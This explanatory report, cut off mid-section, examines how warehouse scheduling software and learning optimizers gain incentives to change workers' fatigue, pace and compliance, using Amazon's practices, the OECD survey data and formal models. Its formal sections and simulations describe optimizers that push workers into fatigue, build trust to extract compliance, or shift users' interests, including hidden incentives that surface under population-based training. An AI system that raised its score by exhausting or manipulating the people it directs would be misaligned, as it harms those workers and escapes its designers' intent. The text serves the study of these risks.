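# When AI schedules people: the incentive to change workers' fatigue, pace and compliance, and how to measure and limit it

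## How workers become part of a scheduling system's environment

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work: assigning tasks, or monitoring, evaluating or disciplining workers. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it by the task the software takes over, so the software need not include artificial intelligence. It first became common on ride-hailing and delivery platforms. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti, Jelenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it then spread rapidly into logistics, retail and healthcare.

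A program that assigns work usually tries to improve some number, such as items handled per hour. That number depends partly on how tired, fast and practised the workers are and how reliably they follow instructions, all of which the assignments affect. Output can therefore rise because the software arranged the work better, for instance with shorter walks, or because its instructions changed the workers, for instance by making them hurry. The software has an influence incentive when it scores higher because the workers changed. Researchers call this an "instrumental control incentive" and have a formal test for it.

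### One picker's shift

Order picking means fetching the items in customers' orders from storage. When an order arrives, warehouse software splits it into order-lines (each a product and a quantity) and decides which picker gets them. Where pickers walk the aisles, the software also decides their route. In robotised warehouses, the picker stands at a station, takes items from tall containers that robots move around, turns, and puts the items in a bin.

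The fullest public account of what happens next comes from the US Senate HELP Committee's December 2024 report on its investigation of Amazon's warehouses. At many stations, an on-screen timer resets to zero at every scan. Amazon calls the time between scans "takt time", a manufacturing term. One worker told the committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less over a shift, and that stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine counted against his average. Another had to average seven seconds. Workers also have to meet an hourly rate. The highest rate a picker reported was 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds; three others reported 350.

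The software also adds up what Amazon calls "unknown idle time", which accrues when a worker is logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. In December 2023, one employee had 48 such minutes in a morning and explained that he had needed the restroom several times. His manager deducted 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Each week, Amazon also compares eligible workers with others in the same job and building, and the slowest five percent may face discipline. In an internal document from 2020, Amazon narrowed this group to those working at half the expected rate or less. Repeated discipline ends in dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this seldom happens.

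Amazon rejected the committee's report as selective and outdated, and noted that the staff had spoken to 135 of its more than 800,000 employees in the United States. This objection weakens the evidence on individual rates, which comes mostly from interviews and is not enough to establish how common a seven-second target is. It matters less for the idle-time rule, the weekly comparison and the written warning, which are documented in Amazon's own letters and records. The company also does not deny having expectations, which it bases on what the team at a site accomplishes in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season.

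### Reward, state, policy and horizon

An optimizer is software that chooses actions to raise a numerical score, either by a fixed calculation or by learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that scored higher. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022) describes a research system that uses RL to direct human pickers and robot vehicles together.

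Such a system tries to increase a number called its reward. In the 2022 paper, the measure to improve is the pick rate, in order-lines per hour. An action might be "send this picker to that shelf". The state is the set of conditions that determine what the next action will achieve: where the pickers and vehicles are, which orders are open, and whether the picker has been on her feet for nine hours. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state.

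The horizon is how far ahead the system counts rewards. Designers commonly set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after, and so on. With γ = 0 only the next step matters. With γ = 0.99 and one step a minute, the next hundred minutes carry a little under two-thirds of the total weight.

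An optimizer's horizon affects which schedule workers get. In a made-up example, a hurried schedule yields 110 items in the first hour and, because the picker is then tired, 85 in the second, while a steady schedule yields 100 in each. An optimizer that counts only the first hour selects the hurried schedule, and one that weighs both hours equally selects the steady one, by 200 to 195. But if a fresh picker takes over after the first hour, the first picker's fatigue no longer lowers the score, and the optimizer selects the hurried schedule again. A longer horizon is not always better for workers. If a measure lowers output today but makes people work faster for months afterwards, only an optimizer that counts those months can score it as a gain.

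Research models often leave out the worker's condition. The 2022 system treats all pickers as alike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Order Picking in Warehouse Operations* (2024) assumes that the picker, human or machine, carries out every routing decision flawlessly. The paper acknowledges that this excludes human behavioral factors. A system trained only in such a model cannot learn to tire workers out, because its simulated pickers do not tire. If the same software keeps learning in a real warehouse, fatigue and reluctance will affect its score whether or not the designers included them as variables.

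### What the system can record and what it can move

The worker state is the part of the state that lies in people, mainly their fatigue, pace, skill and compliance. The system observes all four mainly through the scanner. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, found in *Employee monitoring* (2024) that each scan in Amazon's French warehouses fed indicators of the employee's quality, productivity and inactivity. One flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, another flagged ten minutes or more without a scan, and a third covered interruptions of one to ten minutes. The CNIL fined the company €32 million. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled the indicators lawful, objected only to Amazon's keeping them for 31 days, and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026).

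Pace is the easiest of the four to record because it is the number of scans over time. The system can change it by showing a timer, a target or a ranking. Many Amazon stations also run games in which a worker advances by working faster. A low-level manager showed the Senate HELP Committee an internal audit tool, according to which workers who use the games become 20% more productive over time than those who do not. That comparison proves little by itself, because faster workers may be more likely to play. Amazon replied that the games are voluntary and are not meant to speed anyone up.

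Fatigue is much harder to observe. Some firms monitor it directly, but a scanner gives only indirect signs, such as longer gaps and more errors, which a broken conveyor could also cause. A scheduling system affects fatigue through ordinary decisions about how many items a worker handles, how heavy they are, which shelves they come from and what breaks the worker gets. These decisions can lower fatigue as well as raise it. Amazon uses algorithms that direct employees to items stored between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and reported average improvements of 5% in the cumulative forces on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. Software that chooses the shelf affects the load on the worker's back, even if its designers considered only walking distance.

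Changes in skill show up over weeks, in error rates and in the time a worker needs for each kind of task. Assignments affect skill because people get better at what they do often. Coaching and training also affect it, and the CNIL found that Amazon used scanner data to decide on both, as well as to reassign people during the day. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* lists jobs that the scanner cannot fully track, including moving bins, checking for process errors and training new colleagues. An optimizer that scores only scanned work gains nothing by assigning an experienced picker to teach, unless it plans far enough ahead to count the newcomer's later output.

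Compliance is how reliably a person follows the system's instructions. The software can measure it by comparing each instruction with the next scan. Warnings may raise compliance, and so may instructions that make sense to the worker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Picker Routing Problem in Warehousing* (Dunn, Charkhgard and colleagues, 2024) describes a routing method with an option to make routes seem less complex to the picker.

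Sometimes managers are the ones who do not comply with a scheduling system. In 2026 Business Insider reported on an Amazon pilot of software that decides where warehouse staff should work. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) recounts that managers kept overriding the software, often because they feared it would leave their area short of people. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that some managers edited time records to hide staff hours. According to internal documents, good recommendations were not enough without enforcement, and one planning document named enforcement as the end goal for 2026. Amazon disputed the premise, saying that the pilot covers a small number of US warehouses, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the reporting drew on an early planning document. Still, the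 documents show that the software's results depend on compliance, and that people at the company, rather than the software, set out to increase it.

### Fixed rules, retrained forecasts and reinforcement learning

Deployed systems differ in whether workers' reactions can change what the software does next. In systems with fixed rules they can't, because the software only applies rules that people wrote, such as flagging ten minutes without a scan, listing the slowest five percent of workers, or sending the picker down each aisle in turn. Dunn and colleagues note that warehouses often route pickers with simple, suboptimal methods because the problem is complex and the answer has to come quickly. Some fixed rules do optimize, for example by calculating a short walking route. But a fixed rule that wears people out will keep doing so in the same way until somebody rewrites it.

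Forecasting models that firms retrain are a less obvious case. Such a model might predict how many items a team will handle tomorrow, and a separate calculation turns the prediction into a staffing plan. The firm then retrains the model on recent records, which the last plan helped to produce. If that plan assigned so few workers that they hurried, the new model will predict a faster team, and the next plan may assign even fewer. This is a ratchet, a rule that raises the target after workers meet it, and it can arise even if no part of the software is designed to increase speed. Amazon's weekly expectations have a similar structure, except that a target based on the team's most recent performance can also fall when the team slows down.

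A scheduling system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trying assignments, observing the reward and adjusting its policy towards whatever increased it. If hurrying workers increased the reward, the policy can come to hurry them without anyone writing that rule or noticing it.

Much algorithmic management does not use RL, and much of it does not use AI at all. The three RL systems above come from research papers, while the timers, rankings and idle-time alerts in the picker's shift need only counting and thresholds. Newer products do not always fit the scheme. Amazon announced Project Eluna in Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*. It is an "agentic" AI model (one that can work through several steps on its own) that helps the people who run a warehouse make decisions, so it can affect pickers only through those people's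 decisions.

The incentive question remains even when the software is simple, because the firm chose which number to raise. The firm can watch that number and adjust the thresholds, so the firm and its software together act as a slow optimizer. At Amazon, according to the Senate HELP Committee, managers must explain to site and regional leaders why a building missed its daily goals. ABC News, in *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, reported the committee's finding that an internal study had linked a temporary pause in speed-related discipline to lower injury risk, but company leaders refused to make the pause permanent because it might hurt productivity. Amazon calls that study flawed. Bowdler and colleagues argue that the effect on workers ultimately depends on such managerial choices, and they want safety assessments of these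 systems "whether or not they include AI". Evidence about quotas and warnings therefore bears directly on the firm's incentive, but only indirectly on what a learning scheduler would do in the firm's place.

### How common these systems are

The best cross-country figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. For its survey, the polling firm Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States between June and August 2024 (Stan 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*). Each manager answered for a workplace of 20 or more people. The survey asked about 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them (including their speed and fatigue) and four for evaluating them. A firm with at least one of these uses counted as an adopter.

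| Share of firms that use software to… | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do any of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The first row does not show most of the difference between countries, because it counts both a French firm with rota software and an American firm with speed tracking, leaderboards and automated sanctions as adopters. More than three-quarters of the US firms use ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms typically use three to five. Software tracks the speed of work in 72% of US firms and 15% of European ones. The share of firms with automated sanctions is about sixteen times as high in the US as in Europe, and sanctions are about the most direct way a system can change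 workers' pace and compliance. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. That is plausible, but a one-time survey of six countries cannot separate the effect of the law from that of union strength or management custom. Nearly every US firm that reported any tool reported all three kinds, which may be accurate or may partly reflect a readiness to answer yes.

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 60% of surveyed managers who use the tools thought their own decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28%), followed by difficulty in following the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27% each). Nearly 90% said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation. The survey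 did not test whether the safeguards work, and TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, objects that the consultations mainly reach managers.

Managers gave all these answers, and the results count firms rather than workers. They also do not show how many of the systems learn. Stan interprets the survey as showing that most of the tools are not AI, while the OECD brief describes them only as "not necessarily AI-powered".

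## Formal analysis: when a scheduler gains by changing its workers

The OECD's survey shows how many firms let software direct or rate their workers, but not which of those systems would score higher by hurrying people or wearing them out. An analyst can answer part of that question before anyone runs the software, by working out what the assignments affect and which of those things influence the score.

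### Tracing a path from the assignment to the reward

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. One node stands for the decision, another for the reward, and the rest for other things that matter to the problem. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

In the diagram for a picker, arrows run from the assignment to her walking distance, her pace and her fatigue. An arrow runs from each of these to output, and another runs from output to the reward. Arrows can also point into the assignment, for instance from the scanner record, to show what the system observes when it decides.

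Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to test for influence incentives. An incentive to change some variable X is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The picker's diagram contains the path assignment → fatigue → output → reward, so an incentive to change her fatigue is possible. The system has no incentive to change the experience she had before the firm hired her, because no assignment can change it, even though it raises output. It also has no incentive to influence her backache in the week after she leaves the firm, because nothing that the system scores depends on it, even though the assignments may have caused it.

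The definition behind the test uses a hypothetical. Let U be the reward, and let X_d be the value that X would take under some other decision d. Then U with X set to X_d is the reward the system would get if X took that value while everything else stayed as the best decision leaves it. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some d makes this expected reward differ from the ordinary one:

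E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

The path test can rule out an incentive, because no set of numbers produces one without a path, but it cannot establish that a given warehouse has one. Everitt and colleagues prove by construction that whenever a path exists, some set of numbers produces the incentive, but the warehouse's numbers may differ. They also note that the method does not measure how strong an incentive is, requires the analyst to know what affects what, and works poorly when causal relations change over time. It covers a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

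The diagram also has to describe the setting in which the system receives its reward. A diagram of a real warehouse needs an arrow from assignment to fatigue, which would be absent for a simulator whose pickers never tire.

### A fresh worker and a tired one

In a made-up example, a scheduler sets one worker's pace for each shift, and its reward is the number of units she handles.

| Worker at the start of the shift | Steady pace | Pushed pace |
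|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 100 units, and she stays fresh | 130 units, and she is tired next shift |
| Tired | 60 units, and she recovers | 95 units, and she stays tired |

An optimizer with a one-shift horizon pushes both fresh and tired workers, because pushing yields more than not pushing in either case (130 versus 100 for a fresh worker, 95 versus 60 for a tired one).

With a fresh worker and a horizon of two shifts, the scheduler compares four plans. Steady work in both shifts yields 200 units, pushing in both yields 225, and pushing first and then letting the worker recover yields 190. The best plan is steady work followed by a push, which yields 230. The push comes last because the fatigue it causes then falls outside the horizon. Longer plans with a fixed end also put the push last, so a scheduler that plans only up to Christmas has an incentive to push just before Christmas.

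If the work goes on indefinitely, steady work produces the most, averaging 100 units a shift. Always pushing averages 95, as does alternating between a push shift and a recovery shift.

Most learning systems have a discount factor γ rather than a fixed end date. If γ applies per shift, steady work forever is worth 100/(1 − γ), and pushing forever is worth 130 + 95γ/(1 − γ). Steady work is worth more when γ exceeds 6/7 (about 0.857). The threshold is slightly higher, at 0.875, for a worker who is already tired, because the optimizer must first give up 35 units to let her recover. When γ is between these two values, the optimizer keeps a worker in whichever state she starts in, fresh or tired.

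These thresholds require a per-minute discount factor very close to 1. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so with a factor of 0.99 per minute, the next shift carries only 0.99^480, or about 0.8 percent, of the weight of the present one, and the optimizer pushes workers. It would need a factor of about 0.9997 per minute to favor steady work.

A long horizon protects the worker only if exhausting her lowers average output. Suppose a tired worker at a steady pace yields 80 units instead of 60. Alternating then averages 105, so even an optimizer with an unlimited horizon gains by exhausting her every other shift.

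Replacement has a larger effect. With 60 units again, suppose that each time the scheduler pushes a tired worker, she leaves with probability 1/2 and a fresh worker takes her place. Under constant pushing, the scheduler then has a fresh worker in a third of shifts and a tired one in two-thirds, for an average of 130/3 + 2 × 95/3 = 106.7.

| Average units per shift in the long run | Original numbers | Recovery shift yields 80 | Half of tired, pushed workers replaced |
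|---|---|---|---|
| Always steady | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push and recover in turn | 95 | 105 | 95 |
| Always push | 95 | 95 | 106.7 |

An optimizer that always pushes must replace a worker every three shifts. If each replacement subtracts c units from its total, the average falls to 106.7 − c/3, which is below 100 when c exceeds 20. More generally, if a tired worker is replaced with probability p after each pushed shift, pushing beats steady work when p(30 − c) is greater than 5. When c = 0, this means pushing is better if more than one in six tired workers leaves after each pushed shift.

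The replacement cost c can affect the scheduler's choices only if it is part of the scheduler's own reward. A firm may spend the equivalent of far more than 20 units on recruiting and training each newcomer, but if another department pays and the scheduler's reward counts only items handled, c is zero in that reward. No one's reward includes the harm to the worker who left.

### Tiring people by accident

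Under the definition of Everitt and colleagues, the optimizer in the two-shift plan has an influence incentive on the worker's fatigue, because the first assignment affects the score through her fatigue. The best plan yields 100 + 130 = 230 units. If the first shift's output stayed at 100 but the worker had the fatigue she would have had after a push, the second shift would yield 95 and the total would fall to 195. The optimizer acts on this incentive by keeping her fresh for the second shift.

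With a one-shift horizon, the optimizer gains by raising her pace, so it has an influence incentive on pace. It also tires her every time, but by this definition it has no incentive to do so, because her fatigue in the next shift comes after everything it scores and changing that fatigue would not change its 130 units.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that covers this case. It compares how a person changes under the system with how they would have changed under an "inaction policy", in which the system does nothing. An incentive for influence exists if the two differ under every optimal policy, whether or not the system gains from the difference. The paper is about people's preferences, beliefs and emotions, so applying the definition to fatigue extends it, but the comparison works the same way.

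The two definitions also disagree about the long horizon. Under the narrow definition, an optimizer that keeps a worker fresh indefinitely has an incentive to influence her fatigue, because her freshness raises its score. Under the broader definition, it has no such incentive if the comparison is with ordinary steady work, because that work would have left her just as fresh.

Whether a scheduler counts as influencing workers therefore depends largely on the baseline. Doing nothing is a poor baseline because a warehouse scheduler that does nothing assigns no work. An analyst needs a reference policy, a scheduling rule with which to compare the new system's effect on workers. If the reference is an old rule that pushed everyone hard, a new scheduler that lets people recover also counts as influencing them. The broader definition covers beneficial changes as well as harmful ones, so someone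 still has to judge whether a change is harmful.

Carroll and colleagues defend including accidental side effects on practical grounds. Earlier work often assumed that these are milder than influence from which a system gains, but the assumption failed for a simulated recommender system in some of that same work. A picker is just as tired either way, but the distinction matters to whoever has to fix the system. Suppose that a router scores only walking distance and happens to send the same person to the heavy shelves all day. Telling it to share out the heavy items among routes of nearly equal length may solve most of the problem with little added walking, because the router gains nothing from her fatigue. Suppose instead that the score rises because people hurry. If the firm removes the on-screen timer, the optimizer still gains from any other action that makes them hurry. Designers can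 also change the score so that it no longer rises when people hurry, an option discussed later with the other technical limits.

Carroll and colleagues describe three ways the horizon affects these incentives. A longer horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible, gives influence that lowers reward at first time to make up the loss, and takes in later losses that a shorter horizon would leave out. The fresh and tired worker illustrates the third effect. These effects can oppose each other within one problem. In an example they constructed, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five steps, worthwhile from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen on. The incentive therefore doesn't always grow or always shrink as the horizon lengthens.

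### Short-sighted systems with far-sighted selection

Making the system short-sighted is an appealing remedy for slow kinds of influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether short-sighted learners remain short-sighted. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system's behavior changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing them to be easier to predict.

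One of their tests closely resembles the tired-worker case. A learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. The learner's discount factor is zero, so it should ignore the next step and always defect, just as a one-shift scheduler always pushes the worker. Ordinary trial-and-error training almost always produced a learner that defected.

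The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still had a discount factor of zero. Those that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points, scored better and were copied. Cooperation also arose without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning, also with a discount factor of zero, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The learner sometimes explored at random but mostly repeated its previous move, so cooperative moves tended to follow cooperative moves, and it credited the present move with points that the previous one had earned.

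A firm can build such an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it runs one-shift schedulers at fifty sites and every quarter copies the settings of the best sites to the worst. With the numbers in the first table, sites that happen to keep a steady pace average 100 and sites that push their workers average 95, so the copying spreads the steady pace. If half of the tired workers leave and replacements cost the sites nothing, sites that push average 106.7, and the copying spreads pushing instead. In either case, an engineer who inspects the scheduler will find only a one-shift horizon, because the copying happens outside it.

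In a simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that the outer loop improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so weak systems may look safer than strong ones. Like the simpler tests, the simulation had influence built in. It shows that the training method can bring out an incentive that was already there, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in deployed software.

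### Retraining on records the system has shaped

A forecasting model can change workers without planning to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new records, but the retrained model's predictions then change the outcomes again.

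Their example is a biased coin, but it transfers easily to a warehouse. A model predicts whether a picker will meet the required rate, knowing only whether she is experienced or new. When predictions don't affect the outcome, 70% of experienced pickers and 30% of new ones meet the rate. Now suppose managers give better assignments to pickers with good predictions. A picker's real chance then rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point her prediction is above 50, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

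The first model predicts that 70% of experienced pickers will succeed. Once managers act on that prediction, 74% do. The next model predicts 74%, which raises the actual figure to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%. For new pickers it settles at 25%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best fit for the records it produces, as it is here once the figures settle. Retraining would then change nothing, and the predictions would match the outcomes. Yet because of the model, five in every hundred new pickers miss the rate when they would otherwise have met it.

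In this example, retraining moves people by accident, and an optimizer that took its own effect into account would move them further. To minimize its squared error, it would predict 83% for experienced pickers and 17% for new ones, and the real figures would move to about 77% and 23%. These predictions are too extreme, but the squared error still falls because the outcomes have become less random.

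Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If either condition fails, the models may never settle.

### The ratchet

Targets based on past performance create the same kind of loop. Two workers handle 90 and 110 items an hour. Each week the firm sets the target at the previous week's mean. The faster worker keeps the same pace, and the slower one closes half the gap between her rate and the target.

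The first target is 100, so she rises to 95, and the mean becomes 102.5, which is the second target. She then rises to 98.75, which makes the third target 104.4. Each new target equals 27.5 plus three-quarters of the old one, so the gap between the target and 110 shrinks by a quarter each week. After ten weeks, the target is 109.4. Each target is only the average of what the two workers have just done, yet the slower worker moves toward the faster one's pace without anyone having decided that she should match it.

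If the faster worker also closed half her gap to the target by slowing down, the mean would stay at 100. So a target that follows the average rises only if something keeps the fast workers fast while the slow ones catch up. Rankings, games and a weekly review of the slowest could all do that. If the slower worker physically cannot exceed 100, the target settles at 105 and she misses it every week.

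This recursion is a special case of one in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). Hardt assumes that the outcome equals a stable part, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the model's last prediction. When β is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to the stable part divided by 1 − β. In the two-worker example the stable part is 27.5 and β is 0.75, so the feedback multiplies the stable part by four. Hardt's main result is that, with suitable adjustments, retraining finds the direction of the stable signal even when the model's influence is very strong. This helps a platform that wants to rank videos more than it helps a picker, because what matters to her is the level at which the target settles.

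Using Hardt's analysis, an outsider can calculate the strength of the feedback, β, from three consecutive targets, because each change is β times the previous one. Here the targets 100, 102.5 and 104.375 rise by 2.5 and then by 1.875, so β is 0.75 and the final level is 110. The outsider can work this out many weeks before the target gets there. As Hardt points out, this method fails if conditions change between rounds. Warehouse targets that vary with the season, such as Amazon's, would first need a seasonal adjustment.

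The analysis so far has assumed that workers react mechanically. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) observes that performative prediction generally does the same, assuming that the data shift smoothly with the model, whereas other theories start from what people want. Martin Weitzman's economic model of ratchets, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), takes the second approach. Its workers know that good results now mean a higher target later, so they have a reason to hold back.

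The size of that reason is easy to work out. Suppose that a worker earns a bonus of one dollar for each item above her target, and that each week her target moves a share k of the way towards what she has just produced. One extra item this week earns a dollar now, but it raises her target, and so lowers her bonus, in every later week by a shrinking amount. If she discounts each week by a factor γ, the part of the dollar that she really keeps is

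(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γk)

With γ = 0.99 and k = 1/4 she keeps about four cents. That is too little to justify almost any extra effort, so she has good reason to hide how fast she can work. If she has a 10% chance of leaving the firm each week, the effective γ falls to 0.891 and she keeps 33 cents, because someone else will probably face the higher target. High turnover therefore weakens the main defense against a ratchet, just as it removed the optimizer's reason to let people recover.

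When a large team shares a target, each worker has almost no individual reason to hold back. In a team of a hundred whose target follows the team's mean, one person's extra item raises everyone's target by a hundredth as much as it would raise a target of her own, so she keeps about 99 cents of her dollar. The hundred together have the same reason to hold back as before, but they can act on it only if they agree to and everyone keeps the agreement. Ranking workers against each other makes such an agreement harder to keep. Later sections use workers' reports and company records to examine whether real targets rise this way.

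### Advice that people may ignore

Compliance, the fourth part of the worker state, enters the formal work as a probability. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider a person who follows an algorithm's recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she has always done:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

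Most optimizers assume θ = 1, meaning that people follow every recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small example of how much this assumption can lose. A person's usual routine is worth 0.50. The algorithm recommends an unfamiliar first step that leads to 0.55 if she also follows the second recommendation. If she takes the first step and then returns to habit, she ends up in a bad state. When she follows each recommendation half the time, the result is worth 0.275, far less than her usual routine. The advice beats that routine only if she follows it more than 95% of the time. They also prove that for any θ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the loss from ignoring partial compliance is arbitrarily large.

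An optimizer can adapt to workers who don't follow its advice by changing the advice. If pickers often skip the second half of a complicated route, a scheduler can recommend a route that still works when they do. The best advice of this kind is provably never worse than the usual routine, and it is no harder to compute than ordinary optimal advice. In a study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues, packers often overruled the software's choice of box. Changing the recommendations that packers were likely to reject reduced overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

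The other response is to raise θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best achievable return never falls as θ rises, because an optimizer can match any result it gets with a less compliant person by sometimes recommending to a more compliant one what she would have done anyway. They conclude that it is "always beneficial" to try to increase compliance.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The theorem does not account for how compliance is obtained, so warnings and dismissals count the same as a clearer explanation. It also assumes that the algorithm's model of the problem is correct. In a second version of the example, the person's habit leads to a state better than any the algorithm recommends. The algorithm alone is still worth 0.55 and habit alone 0.50, but following the advice half the time is worth 0.775. Packers at Alibaba could sometimes use a smaller box than the software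 proposed because they knew that an item folds. A firm that enforces full compliance with imperfect software loses such knowledge. Similarly, how often Amazon managers overrode the staffing software does not show whether they or the software was right.

Under the theorem alone, a scheduler has no influence incentive, because the model treats compliance, θ, as a fixed number that the recommendations cannot change. In the diagrams, an arrow runs from compliance to the reward, but none runs from the decision to compliance. That second arrow does exist for the firm, which can discipline people. It also exists for a scheduler once its instructions affect how willingly people follow the next ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss this case but leave it open, and they suspect that a full treatment would be too hard to compute for complex problems.

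*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of this problem. Its simulated system can advise a construction worker to take a break, for example to drink water. The worker's trust in the system is the probability that she complies. Her accumulated loss of health shrinks when she takes a break and grows when she doesn't. Her trust rises after a warranted recommendation and falls after a needless one. It also falls when the system makes no recommendation and her health gets worse. The system tries to minimize a weighted sum of lost health and lost working time.

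Here the path decision → trust → compliance → health → reward is complete, and how the system uses it depends on how far ahead it plans. For workers whose trust changes quickly, a planner that looked two steps ahead avoided recommending breaks, because the lost work outweighed the small immediate gain in health. A reinforcement-learning system with a long horizon learned to build up trust gradually. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for patients, in which a planner can ask less of a person for a while to keep her engaged, then ask more later.

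In the construction model, influence over compliance benefits the worker because the objective includes her health, with a weight the designers choose. The more weight they put on productivity, the worse her condition must be before the two-step planner recommends a break, and beyond a certain point it recommends none. A scheduler whose objective included only output would have the same reason to build trust, and it would use that trust to get workers to follow its instructions.

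### From an incentive to a behavior

All of these results describe what would raise a score. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three easily confused claims. An incentive is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and experience. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Diagrams and worked examples address only the first claim.

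The gap can be wide, because learners detect some effects much sooner than others. Suppose that the made-up worker's output also varies from shift to shift for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 units. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, an experiment would need about four shifts at each pace to detect the 30-unit gain from pushing a fresh worker. It would need about 140 shifts at each pace to detect that steady work yields more in the long run (100 units versus 95). A learning scheduler faces the same noise, so it could spend months pushing people even though letting them rest would earn it more reward over time. It could also miss a profitable kind of pressure because it never tried the right sequence of assignments.

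Observation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an incentive that exists. A scheduler that leaves its workers alone may have no incentive to change them, or it may have failed to learn to act on one because of too little data, too little capacity or bad luck in training. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests extremely simple, so that a learner could be expected to act on the incentive once it was revealed. A warehouse is more complex, and a diagram doesn't supply the missing numbers, such as how much pushing workers in one shift reduces what they can do in the next.

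## Simulation studies: what learned schedulers do with simulated workers

Simulations supply numbers like these, which researchers often have to assume. A learning system can then run through hundreds of simulated days and settle on the assignments that score best. Which assignments it chooses depends on what the reward counts and on how the researchers model the effects of extra work on a simulated worker.

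### Sending the work to people

The storage containers in a large warehouse, called totes, empty unevenly as orders come in. People and robots free space for new stock by moving items out of half-empty totes into others. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon simulated a learner that decides who does this work (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, 2026). In their model, a person can safely handle any item, but a robot can safely handle only some. A robot station's chance of emptying a tote is roughly one divided by the number of items in it.

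The learner handles one storage slot at a time. It can skip the tote there or send it to a human or robot station to be emptied or filled. A simulated day has 1,440 decision steps, and each round of training covers 30 episodes of ten days. The reward is the number of totes emptied per hour. The state includes the queues at the human and robot stations, the number of large totes on the floor and the contents of the current tote, but nothing about the people at the stations, such as how tired they are.

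Sengupta and colleagues trained one policy for emptied totes alone. They trained another that also had to keep four quantities within limits: the number of large totes, the ratio of totes being emptied to totes being filled, and the queues at human and at robot stations. (How such training works, and why a limit that holds only on average can fail, comes later with the other technical limits.)

| Policy | Totes emptied per hour | Room left under the limit on human queues | Room left under the limit on robot queues |
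|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 61.81 | −563.23 | 743.68 |
| Constrained | 20.52 | 83.21 | 258.23 |
| Random choices | 9.19 | −32.99 | 571.01 |

The unconstrained policy emptied three times as many totes as the constrained one, but it exceeded the limit on human queues by 563.23. It also kept the robot queues shorter than either of the other policies, which suggests that much of its extra output came from sending work to people. Doing so increases the reward because people can handle every item and the simulation doesn't model long queues tiring them.

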